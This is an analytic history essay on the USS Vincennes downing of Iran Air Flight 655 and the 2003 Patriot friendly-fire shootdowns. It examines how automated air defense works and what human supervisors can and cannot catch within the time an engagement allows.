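# The USS Vincennes and Patriot Shootdowns and the Human Supervision of Automated Air Defense

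## How automated air defense works and what a human supervisor does in it

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner crossing the Persian Gulf, and killed all 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Crew members on Vincennes misreported correct sensor data, while the Patriot crews believed a display showing missiles that did not exist.

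An air-defense system finds aircraft and missiles, works out which are threats, and shoots those down before they reach a ship, a base or a city. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of how such systems have changed their operators' work, Bode and Watts (2021) list four main parts: radars, a command module that processes the radar data, launchers, and the missiles or shells they fire. Air defense was automated gradually. In the Second World War, US Navy gunners tracked enemy aircraft by hand while a gunsight corrected their aim for the distance the aircraft would travel before the shells arrived. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles later left people less time to react, and computers took over more of the work. By 2017, at least 89 states operated air-defense systems, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count that Bode and Watts cite. Vincennes carried Aegis,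 a ship's combat system with several settings for how much it does on its own. Patriot, the US Army's land-based system, has one mode in which it waits for an operator's authorization to fire and another in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

### The steps of an engagement

A radar detects an object when enough of its pulse bounces back to stand out from the background noise. At this point, that echo is the only evidence of the object. Hills or the curve of the earth can hide a low-flying object, and electromagnetic interference can produce a signal when no object is there. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, attributes the false missile in the F/A-18 case to such interference.

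The computer then links successive echoes into a track, the record of one object's position, height, speed and heading. Because it must infer which track each new echo belongs to, it can swap the tracks of two aircraft that cross. It can also create two tracks for one aircraft when two radars measure slightly different positions. Crews can make mistakes even when the tracks are accurate. To tell whether an aircraft is climbing, an operator must compare its height at several moments. He may misread a height or take it from the wrong track, then report it by voice to people who are looking at something else.

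The system classifies each track as a type of object, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, mostly by its speed and trajectory. A jet descending fast toward a battery may move much like a missile for some seconds, and Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile. Hawley calls such software "brittle", meaning that it sorts ordinary cases reliably but handles ambiguous ones badly.

Identification is the judgment of whether a track is friendly, hostile or unknown. In its field manual on air and missile defense, the U.S. Army (2020) treats classification as a task within identification and includes nationality among the features to classify. Keeping the two terms separate helps because a crew can correctly classify a track as an aircraft but wrongly identify it as an enemy.

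The decision to fire draws on an estimate of what the object is heading for and when it will arrive, and on the rules of engagement, the orders that say when a unit may fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), doctrine for all the US services, has three standing levels of permission. Under "weapons free" a unit may shoot at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" it may shoot only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defense or on a direct order. One battery may therefore fire at an unknown track that its neighbor must leave alone. These rules take the label on the track as given, so a wrong label can lead a crew to a wrong shot by correct procedure. (The Joint Chiefs issued a newer edition in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair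 Operations*.)

After launch, the interceptor flies toward a predicted meeting point, and some types turn on their own seeker for the last stretch. The seeker homes on whatever it finds there, so if the track was false, it may home on an aircraft that nobody meant to shoot at. A Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight, as Hawley shows in his outline of the system's decision cycle, but a gunner who fires a Stinger, a small missile that guides itself after launch, cannot. An abort also depends on someone still having doubts after launch and on new evidence arriving before the missile reaches its target.

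### What a missing reply proves

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The civil mode returns a number that air traffic controllers assign. Mode 4, the encrypted military mode in use in 2003, required a key that only friendly forces held, so a correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A civil code is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is civilian, because military aircraft can transmit one too, and an operator can attach one aircraft's reply to another aircraft's track.

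Failure to answer an IFF query is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Its transponder may be broken or switched off, its cryptographic key may be out of date, its wing may block the antenna, or the equipment that sends the query may be faulty. Airliners carry no military key. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to arrange ways for aircraft that cannot identify themselves to return safely, and note that many small friendly drones have no IFF and look like hostile ones.

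The chance that an aircraft is hostile when it doesn't answer an identification signal depends as much on the mix of traffic as on the equipment. In an invented example, 96 friendly and 4 hostile aircraft are in the air, one friendly transponder in twenty fails to answer, and no enemy answers. About five friendly and four hostile aircraft are then silent, so most of the silent aircraft are friendly, even though the test correctly identifies 95 percent of friendly aircraft and all hostile ones.

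In November 2001 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a senior Pentagon committee, ordered the US services to strengthen their procedures for Mode 4, the encrypted mode. The order led to the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual that the services approved in December 2002, three months before the first Patriot shootdown.

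Crews can also identify an aircraft by matching a pilot's report over a secure radio to the radar contact, or by having another pilot look at it. Friendly aircraft keep to agreed routes, heights and times, and a unit may assume that an aircraft is hostile if it breaks those rules and nothing else identifies it. A damaged friendly jet with a broken transponder may do both if it takes a short way home. Aegis and Patriot can also assign identities automatically, which saves time in a crowded sky. The Joint Chiefs warn that this function can lead crews to fire on friendly or civilian aircraft, and that it can also protect an enemy aircraft by labeling it a friend.

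### Why a battery fears anti-radiation missiles

An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions. A battery has to transmit to detect targets and defend others, but its transmissions also reveal its position. If the crew shuts the radar down, the missile may lose the signal it is following, but the battery can no longer detect targets. As partial remedies, the U.S. Army recommends keeping a radar silent until late in an engagement or having several radars transmit at different times from different places.

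A track classified as a missile heading for the battery frightens a crew more than most, and it also changes who may decide to fire. US commanders always keep the right to defend their own units, whatever restrictions apply to other shots, so they can fire at such a missile without the permission from headquarters that they might need for a bomber heading to a distant city. Hawley writes that the Tornado engagement was a permissible act of self-defense given the system's classification. A misclassification of this kind can therefore let a crew fire without a permission it would otherwise have had to request.

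### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A hypothetical track appears 40 miles from a battery and closes at 6 miles a minute. It gives no IFF reply, and the computer labels it a hostile aircraft.

With a person in the loop, the system cannot fire until that person authorizes the shot. The computer recommends an engagement, and the operator queries the aircraft again, calls headquarters and decides whether to fire. If she is distracted, the system does not fire, and an enemy may get through.

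With a person on the loop, which engineers also call supervisory control, the computer acts on its own while the operator watches and can intervene. She has to make the same query and the same call before the system fires. If she is distracted, the missile will launch and may kill someone on her own side.

When the human supervisor is out of the loop, the battery selects a track and fires at it, and no one can intervene. People make their last decisions when they switch the system on and set its limits.

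The operator could have the same equipment and knowledge in the first two cases, but doing nothing has a different result in each. In a short engagement, the operator is likely to do nothing.

Bode and Watts draw the lines differently, using five levels of control. They count a person who approves targets selected by a program as "on the loop," even though the weapon waits for her approval. They argue that when the engagement runs at machine speed, the approval becomes in effect a time-restricted veto. The simpler distinction is more useful for explaining the mechanics of a mistaken shot, because it is based on what happens when nobody acts. But Bode and Watts's argument is still a warning that a required button press proves little about whether anyone judged the target.

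### How long a person has

Distance and speed set the time for a decision:

decision window = (range at which the crew notices the threat − last useful firing range) ÷ closing speed − delays

The imaginary track is 40 miles away and closing at 6 miles a minute. If the last useful shot is at 10 miles, the crew has (40 − 10) ÷ 6 = 5 minutes, before subtracting delays. The system might take 30 seconds to form a steady track, the operator might spend a minute on the IFF query and the display, and the call to headquarters might take 90 seconds, which would leave 2 minutes for judgment.

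The last useful firing range also depends on the target's speed. The U.S. Army defines a "keep-out range" as the distance from whatever the battery protects at which a hit still keeps the attack from having its intended effect. The interceptor must reach the target before the target gets that close. If the keep-out range is 7 miles and the interceptor flies for half a minute, a target moving at 6 miles a minute covers 3 miles during that flight, so the battery must launch while the target is still 10 miles away. A target moving at 12 miles a minute covers 6 miles, so the battery must launch by 13. If the battery notices this faster target at 40 miles, the window is (40 − 13) ÷ 12, or two and a quarter minutes. That is less than half the slower target's window and too short for the three minutes of delay in that case. An object closing at a mile a second would cross the 30 miles between notice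 and the slower target's last-launch point in 30 seconds.

The example so far assumes a person in the loop, who can wait until the last useful moment to decide. A supervisor on the loop may have much less time, because an automatic system can launch sooner. If it launches when the hypothetical aircraft is 35 miles away, she has 50 seconds to veto the launch. After that, she can only abort the missile in flight.

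Short-range weapons leave a supervisor even less time. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021) lists a response time of five to six seconds for Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun that protects ships against missiles, and six seconds for the French Crotale NG. The catalogue relies on open sources, and Watts and Bode caution that they could not confirm the exact capabilities of any system. The order of magnitude is plausible, though, because Goalkeeper reaches about two kilometers, and a missile flying at 300 meters a second covers that distance in under seven seconds. A person can hardly examine a target in that time, so people make their decisions beforehand, about where the weapon may operate and when to turn it on.

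### What a useful override requires

A supervisor who has the power to stop a shot can prevent a mistake only if she also has time, information from outside the system she is checking, the skill to interpret that information, and the authority to act on it. Time comes first because getting the information, interpreting it, and acting on it all take time.

A supervisor needs information from outside the track to check it, because looking at a faulty track again only repeats the fault. If the radar shows a missile that is not there, the missile's speed, height and predicted impact point all come from the same error, so their agreement does not confirm the track. A neighboring radar, a flight schedule or radio contact can show that the track is wrong. The Vincennes shootdown shows that people can also introduce the error, in which case the supervisor needs to check their spoken reports against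 the instruments. People also tend to rely on automated systems more than the systems' reliability warrants, which psychologists call automation bias, so contrary evidence has to be plain enough to be noticed.

Bode and Watts say supervisors should understand the situation, how the system chooses targets, and its known weaknesses, and should be able to question the machine's choice. Hawley is less hopeful that crews can meet this standard. He argues that a poorly trained crew in practice makes an automated weapon fully automatic, and that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. But he does not want operators to intervene constantly. A supervisor also needs the skill to leave a correct shot alone, because when many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who distrust the system and hold it back can let some through.

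The person who notices an error may not have the authority to correct it. US doctrine places the commanders who can authorize a shot in a chain, and the Joint Chiefs stress that authority must be clear before a short missile engagement begins. The authority to stop a shot must be just as clear. If an operator suspects that a track is false but must ask a superior before canceling the launch, both of them have to decide in the time that remains.

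## Explanations of the Vincennes error and the Navy's response

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's coast, and climbed toward the ship. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, and Captain Will Rogers of Vincennes fired on it after his crew misidentified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. In the last half minute before he decided, they also told him that it was descending toward the ship when it was climbing. Nobody disputes these mistakes, but people have since argued about why the crew made them and whether the false report of a descent mattered.

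The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains most of the evidence. It includes the inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments by two of his superiors: General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the airliner's height and IFF replies second by second. He had no recording of the internal voice circuit on which Rogers received reports, so the only evidence of what people told Rogers is their own memory.

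### Stress and "scenario fulfillment"

The reports of falling altitude came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the officers around Rogers. The altitude on his console was rising the whole time, and Crist concluded that the coordinator could not have been reading from it. Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously alters new information until it fits. The coordinator was certain that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings. On this account, he perceived a descent because a steady climb did not fit an attack.

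Parts of his testimony support the idea. He said he spoke up at every gap on the circuit because he feared the officers, busy with Iranian gunboats, would forget the aircraft. He thought the officer above him was weak, and Fogarty believed he had started to act as a leader himself. Toward the end he was reportedly yelling.

The timing fits that explanation less well. The coordinator heard the F-14 identification when the airliner was more than 30 miles away, yet the heights reported to Rogers stayed correct for about three more minutes, until the range fell to 15 miles. A fixed belief should have distorted the earlier figures too, unless the pressure of the last minute made the difference. Fogarty also offered two simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out only ranges, which his listeners took for heights, or he may have swapped the two numbers on his console. The first is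 easy to imagine because he was reporting when the airliner was 11, 10 and 9 miles away, and those numbers could be mistaken for thousands of feet. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe wasn't sure that they had concluded this independently.

Scenario fulfillment explains why nobody questioned the report more convincingly than it explains the report itself. The doctors developed their explanation afterward to account for a single event, and it would fit almost any mistake that matched what the crew expected. If they were right, telling the coordinator to be careful would have achieved little because he believed what he was saying, so someone else had to read the number to catch the error.

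### What the screens left out

Rogers and his senior officers faced four large screens, each 42 inches square. According to the Department of Defense, these could display a track's identity, position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. To find that, an officer had to check a small readout on a console. The large screen in front of the senior air-defense officer showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the route was 20 miles wide. Rogers counted the aircraft's distance from the centerline, a little over three miles, among his reasons for suspicion.

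The equipment also contributed to the false F-14 identification. The operator had to set by hand the area from which the IFF indicator accepted replies, and that area did not move with the aircraft he had selected. The identification supervisor left it near Bandar Abbas airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off. He probably picked up the military code of an aircraft on the ground and attributed it to the airliner.

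Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci watched a partial reconstruction on an Aegis mock-up at Wallops Island. Crowe then proposed that the Navy look at a way to mark tracks as ascending or descending on the large screens. He also recommended more "human engineering" of the displays, so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest without shifting his attention back and forth.

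The evidence for this explanation is solid, because anyone can inspect the equipment. But the explanation doesn't account for the coordinator, whose console displayed the aircraft's altitude and who still reported that it was descending when it was climbing. It does suggest a simple aid to supervision. If the large screen had shown an arrow beside the track to indicate climb or descent, anyone near Rogers could have contradicted the report without using a console.

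### A missing double check

On the way to the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-defense officer to a seat beside his own, as coordinator of air defense for the whole US force. The coordinator for the ship itself was now an officer whom Crist described as inexperienced and qualified only by on-the-job training. Fogarty found that this officer worked largely as a console operator. The tapes recorded him pressing "engage" several times before he had selected a weapon. Another operator, waiting for him to finish the authorization, requested a guidance radar more than 20 times.

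The senior officer beside Rogers had too many jobs, including speaking for the ship on the command radio about both the gun battle and the air picture. When he heard that the aircraft was descending, he passed this to Rogers as fact, although the console directly in front of him showed it climbing. Crist thought the rearrangement had in effect removed a double check, but that Rogers could not have foreseen this.

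Crowe wrote that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, but also that one of the two air-defense officers should confirm any important report that changes the situation just as the captain is about to fire. Confirming only those reports would largely avoid the problem of checking everything, since few reports are of that kind and the one on the Vincennes could have been checked at a glance.

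The rearrangement does not fully explain the error, because correct information also went unused elsewhere. One officer on Vincennes jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment, but the identification did not change. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crewmen judged the track to be a regular airliner. One remembered telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it.

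Still, this explanation gives the strongest reason to think better supervision could have caught the error. The senior officer beside Rogers had the right instrument, the skill to read it, and the authority to correct the report, but no habit or rule made him check the instrument.

### The changed track number

According to a later account, the error arose from a reused track number. Ships in the Gulf shared their tracks over a radio data link, and each ship assigned new tracks numbers from its own block. When two ships detected the same aircraft, the Aegis computer could recognize the match and keep only one number. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and within about a minute the computer on Vincennes had adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly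 strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the southeast. From then on, an officer who asked about 4474, or typed it into a console, would have received data for the strike aircraft instead of the airliner.

In her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) traced this account to Rogers himself. He gave it in a talk to students there in August 1990 and in interviews in 1991 and 1992, and described it as only part of the explanation. Dotterway used regression and correlation to compare the heights, speeds and ranges that witnesses remembered with those on the tapes, and concluded that the results supported his account. She also judged that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought. Bode and Watts repeat the account, adding that the second aircraft was a US Navy A-6 landing on a carrier, and treat the change of number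 as the apparent source of the false descent.

The investigation's timeline supports part of this. It confirms the renumbering and the reuse of 4474, and it records that one operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, when the aircraft then assigned that number was flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots, but two crew members afterward remembered 445 or 450, and the ship's written report gave 445. These figures are close enough to 448 to suggest that they came from the other aircraft.

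The second 4474 explains the false descent less well. The system dropped it forty seconds after the operator looked at it, before the airliner reached the 15-mile point where the reports to Rogers went wrong. At that moment the other aircraft was also above 11,000 feet, higher than the airliner, so a single look would not have suggested a dive. The information coordinator testified that he had noticed the change of number when the airliner was still more than 30 miles away. Fogarty gave another explanation for the figure of 7,800 feet that several witnesses remembered, concluding that at least one of them was recalling the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

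Fogarty's report rejects a track "crossover," but only in the sense of two aircraft sharing the number 4131, and Rogers described a different fault. The tapes could not settle the question in the captain's case, because the system did not save what he and his two senior officers did at their consoles. The old track number may well explain the false speed, but it is unproven as the cause of the false descent, and the timing counts against it.

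If Rogers was right, a supervisor could have asked a sensible question and received an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft. Selecting the aircraft's symbol on the screen, which the consoles also allowed, would have avoided this because nobody would have had to remember a number.

### The charge of aggressiveness

In the September 1989 issue of the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, Commander David Carlson of USS Sides described the shootdown as the climax of an aggressiveness that Rogers had displayed for weeks. He guessed that the crew had wanted to prove Aegis's worth in the Gulf. "Sea of Lies", a 1992 *Newsweek* article by John Barry and Roger Charles, portrayed Rogers as a captain looking for a fight who had chased gunboats into Iranian waters, and it accused the Navy of covering this up. Crowe told a House committee that July that there had been no cover-up.

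Rogers told Fogarty's inquiry that the gunboats had fired on his helicopter first, and that he had been ready to break off until they turned toward his ships. He had permission to shoot at the aircraft when it was 20 miles away but did not, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He defended his conduct again in *Storm Center* (1992), which he wrote with his wife, Sharon.

The Department of Defense found, as Rogers's critics say, that Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle. The US rules of engagement allowed this only in some circumstances, such as pursuing an attacker who remained an imminent threat, and Fogarty judged that Rogers had applied the rules correctly.

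Critics often contrast Rogers with the captain of Sides, who judged the same aircraft harmless. That captain relied on past experience, the absence of radar emissions and the F-14's poor ability to attack ships, so his judgment did not depend on knowing that the aircraft was an airliner. But the aircraft was going to pass Sides and was flying almost straight at Vincennes, and Sides was not in a gunfight. An experienced officer could see the track as no threat, but he might not have done so in Rogers's position.

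Aggressiveness would explain why the ship was fighting under an airliner's route, with little time and a distracted captain, but not the false altitude reports. If Carlson was right, useful supervision had to come from the ship's superiors before the airliner took off. The task force commander did supervise to some extent. He asked whether the gunboats were leaving and later told Rogers to warn the aircraft before firing. But his data link was down and his staff had not plotted the airline routes in the command room, so he knew only what the Vincennes crew told him about the aircraft.

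### Whether the descent report decided the matter

Crist and Crowe endorsed the same investigation thirteen days apart but disagreed about the central error it examined, the mistaken reports that the aircraft was descending. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal." Crowe thought it unlikely that this information alone would have determined whether Rogers fired. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire. Even at its true height, Crowe argued, the aircraft could still have attacked within the remaining nine miles. Without the F-14 identification, it would have stayed an "unidentified assumed hostile," and he thought Rogers would have treated it the same way.

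Rogers testified that the descent was one indicator among many. Fogarty's opinion, which falls between those of his two superiors, was that Rogers "might not have engaged" had he relied only on the information from his own system. The evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion. Rogers had already held his fire once because a sign of attack was missing, which suggests that he was still weighing evidence and that a correct report of a steady climb might have made him wait. But he was also nearing the distance at which his missiles became less effective, and the aircraft had not answered.

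If, as Crowe argued, the crew would have fired even on an aircraft correctly reported as climbing, then a better check on its altitude would not have saved it, and the fault lay partly in the starting assumption. Task force guidance required ships to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy," and Crist ordered that guidance corrected.

Carlucci and Crowe presented the findings on August 19, 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that they said the crew had made mistakes but had not been negligent, and that nobody would be disciplined. Carlucci had one officer's letter of censure withdrawn. He also announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a battle and for its failure to answer warnings.

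### Iran's case and the settlement

Iran maintained that the United States had shot the airliner down deliberately, which Fogarty denied in his report. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, held its own inquiry in 1988. It found that the airliner could not receive the military distress frequency, on which the ships sent many of their warnings, and that its crew would have struggled to recognize most of the others as meant for them. Fogarty had also found that the standard warnings did not clearly identify which aircraft a ship was addressing. Iran was dissatisfied with the ICAO council's response and took the United States to the International Court of Justice in May 1989. The United States had offered the families compensation soon after the shootdown, although Time magazine found little sympathy for the idea in Congress. In February 1996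 the two governments settled the case and some unrelated claims for $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the families of the Iranian victims. The United States expressed deep regret without accepting legal liability, and the court closed the case without ruling on it.

### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

In 1990 the Navy began a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It had two main lines of work, one on what officers see and the other on how teams talk. Bode and Watts describe a seven-year project after the shootdown that led to a series of changes to the Aegis displays.

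For the first, researchers in San Diego built a prototype decision aid for a ship's captain and his tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. One panel plotted a track's height against its distance from the ship and kept earlier positions visible, so a climbing aircraft drew a rising line. Another listed the evidence for and against each interpretation of a track, and the assumptions behind it. The first panel would have exposed the false descent, and the second directly addressed scenario fulfillment by keeping in view facts that an officer might otherwise dismiss.

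The researchers tested the aid with pairs of experienced officers in simulated air-defense scenarios, some with the aid and some without. Officers who had the aid took more timely defensive actions against real threats and asked fewer questions to clarify what a track was doing. Both results suggest that the aid gave officers a clearer picture of events, but neither directly measures how often they would spare an airliner. Fewer questions are an improvement when the display has already supplied the answers, but they could also mean that officers failed to ask something they needed to, as happened on Vincennes.

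The team training dealt with that problem more directly. Researchers in Orlando developed debriefings in which crews reviewed how well they had exchanged information, communicated clearly, backed one another up, and taken initiative. Backing up included noticing and correcting a teammate's mistake. In a separate experiment, published by Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty in *Human Factors* in 1999, teams of naval officers learned to recognize rising stress and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. In some teams, the leader also gave short, regular summaries of the situation. The trained teams improved on their earlier scores and did better than a control group.

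These were simulations, and the participants were not under fire. The Vincennes case also suggests a limit to the second method. The information coordinator was already volunteering reports at every opportunity, but they were wrong. Volunteered reports help when someone checks them against the instrument.

### Whether this was an automation failure

When the findings leaked, Time reported that some people in Washington suspected the Navy's finding of human error was a way to protect an expensive weapon. It also reported the complaint that the Navy had never tested Aegis adequately. The evidence doesn't support the idea that the radar was wrong. Witnesses on Sides, which was not an Aegis ship, had also seen the aircraft climbing and sending a civil code, and separate intelligence confirmed the code. The Department of Defense found nothing in the data to suggest a fault, and Crowe pointed out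 that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, a judgment left to the crew.

The crew would have done better to rely on the machine more, so this was not a case of automation bias. Some analysts call it "under-trust," meaning that operators ignored or overrode sound information from a system. That term doesn't quite fit, because nothing in the testimony suggests that the officers distrusted Aegis. The senior air-defense officer trusted colleagues he had worked with, who were wrong. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

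Bode and Watts reject "human error" as too simple and attribute the shootdown to the complexity of people and machines working together. The system's design partly supports them, since the large screens did not show altitude and the IFF indicator made it easy to attribute one aircraft's reply to another. But "complexity" can make the failure sound more inevitable than it was. The automation measured the aircraft correctly, and the Navy had designed the control room so that the measurement reached the captain by word of mouth. An officer could have corrected the report by reading one number aloud. Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether that would have stopped the launch.

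## Patriot's automatic mode and the training of its crews, 1984 to 2003

In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless someone stops it, whereas Captain Rogers had to order the shot at Flight 655. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance was not to use this mode. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews routinely used it against ballistic missiles, and the Army had cut their training.

### The control van, the battalion and the Air Force

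A Patriot battalion usually had six batteries, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Each battery had one radar, eight launchers and an engagement control station, a van from which two people ran the engagement. The officer in the van was called the tactical control officer. The battalion had its own command post, the information and coordination central, where a tactical director gave orders to the batteries and kept in touch with other battalions and higher headquarters. An Air Force authority above the battalion gave permission to engage. Fighters and ground-based missiles may go after the same target, so someone has to coordinate them and keep the missiles from hitting the fighters.

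People at three levels could in principle object to a doubtful shot, but the upper two could do so only if they had working communications and enough time. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* quotes a briefing, given after the 2003 invasion, in which the Army's Center for Lessons Learned acknowledged that not every unit had continuous access to the shared air picture. Ballistic missiles also often arrive too soon for a battery to ask the Air Force for permission to fire.

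*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, on which Patriot's semi-automatic mode matches step five and its automatic mode step six. But Hawley describes the change between them as a break in the system's design. Semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the Army's previous missile system. Automatic mode took over nearly the whole engagement sequence and left operators few points at which to influence how the system chose its targets.

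Semi-automatic mode did not guarantee that anyone exercised judgment, either. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, complained that it kept operators involved through keystrokes and switches that the machine could have handled better. He compared this to making a bored operator fill in a logbook, which the operator can do without thinking. Senior officers could believe that a person was deciding when he was only carrying out the computer's decision.

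### A mode built for nuclear war

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it. An engineer at the main contractor once told him that the company had adapted the logic for automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational US defense against long-range ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. The evidence for this is Hawley's memory of that conversation, published decades later, but the two systems did work in a similar way. Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, the computer ran most of the battle.

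That suited Safeguard's job of stopping the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Few friendly objects were likely to be in the way, and failing to fire could lead to the loss of a city. Patriot had to work at much lower altitudes, among friendly jets and civilian traffic. GAO notes that Patriot was designed for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound.

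A little arithmetic shows why the same logic could be right for one system and wrong for the other. Let p be the chance that a track is a real attacker, L the harm if a real attacker gets through, and M the harm of a mistaken shot. Firing is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × M, or

p > M ÷ (L + M)

If letting a nuclear warhead through would be a thousand times worse than wasting an interceptor, the system should fire even when the chance of a real attack is only about one in a thousand. If letting an enemy aircraft through and killing a friendly crew would be equally bad, it should fire only when the chance that the aircraft is hostile is above one half. These numbers are invented, but they show that a firing threshold chosen for one setting should not be used in the other until someone has considered the consequences of a mistake there.

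Patriot also encountered more tracks that were hard to classify, and its "brittle" software, which followed fixed rules, had little capacity to handle them. Operators had to classify these tracks themselves, but automatic mode gave them less time to do so, and a crew that seldom practiced on such tracks would lack the expertise.

### From forbidden mode to normal practice

Even before Patriot reached the field, some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the usual way of operating it. The early studies advised against using automatic mode on aircraft, as did the first guidance to crews. The Army kept the mode because the software already existed and because it thought a mostly automatic defense might be useful in a war with the Soviet Union.

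The argument over automatic mode changed when the Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles. The first upgrade, PAC-1, changed the software so that the radar could track them, and the second, PAC-2, gave the interceptor a new fuse and heavier fragments. Iraq's Scuds flew at about five times the speed of sound, two and a half times as fast as the targets Patriot was designed for. Hawley, who had opposed automatic mode for aircraft, accepts that people cannot work through each step of a ballistic missile engagement in the time available. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic mode and watched it engage Scuds.

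The Army came home delighted with Patriot. According to Hawley, it congratulated itself, grew complacent, and came to rely on automatic mode without justification. He tried to persuade the people developing the system and its training to be cautious, but failed.

The Army's confidence rested on a success rate that was soon disputed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), written by members of a panel appointed by the American Physical Society, reviews the evidence. Patriots had fired at about 44 of the roughly 80 Scuds that came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. In March 1991 the Army reported a 96 percent success rate, which it lowered to 69 percent in May and 59 percent in April 1992. It had high confidence in about 11 of the warhead kills, but congressional auditors found strong evidence for only about four of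 those. Moshe Arens, Israel's defense minister during the war, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

Theodore Postol and George Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the Army's claims by using television footage to measure how far each Scud was from the flash of the Patriot warhead. A Scud high in the atmosphere could travel about 70 meters between two video frames, while a Patriot warhead could destroy it only within 5 to 10 meters. The videos could therefore prove a miss when the gap was large enough, but not a hit. Sullivan and colleagues found most of the technical objections to this method weak and concluded that the Army should have used the footage. They could not settle the true success rate, partly because the Army's analysis was secret and partly because US units had not routinely recorded engagement data. Commanders had feared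 that attaching recorders might shut the system down.

Crews got poor feedback on their shots. When an interceptor's signal ended at the expected moment, a symbol appeared on the operator's screen, even if the warhead had exploded too far from the target to do damage. The system could record such a miss as a kill, so an operator could mistake it for a success.

Even the Army's first figure for Patriot's success rate against Scuds would not have justified trusting automatic mode around aircraft, because it didn't measure how often the system mistook them for missiles, the error that endangers friendly pilots returning past a battery.

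In the worst Patriot failure of that war, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not engage a Scud that hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers on February 25, 1991. GAO traced the failure to the computer's clock. The software introduced a tiny error when it converted the clock's count for its calculations, and the error grew the longer the system ran. After more than 100 hours it was about a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for the Scud 687 meters from where it should have. A supervisor's power to veto launches could not prevent this kind of failure, because the system did not fire. Israeli data had revealed the problem two weeks earlier, and on February 21 the Army warned crews about "very long run times" without telling them how long was too long. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran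 the day after the attack.

### Warnings before 2003

There were also reports from the Gulf War of near misses in which Patriot, in automatic mode, misjudged friendly aircraft. Hawley calls these reports anecdotal and gives no number, so they cannot show how common the problem was, but they gave the Army a reason to look for it.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests showed Patriot misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the test findings did not reach crew training or the procedures for fighting an air battle. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, and the case for using the system safely depended heavily on that assumption. Nobody tested whether operators could do this, though an experiment with ordinary crews and misleading tracks could have checked.

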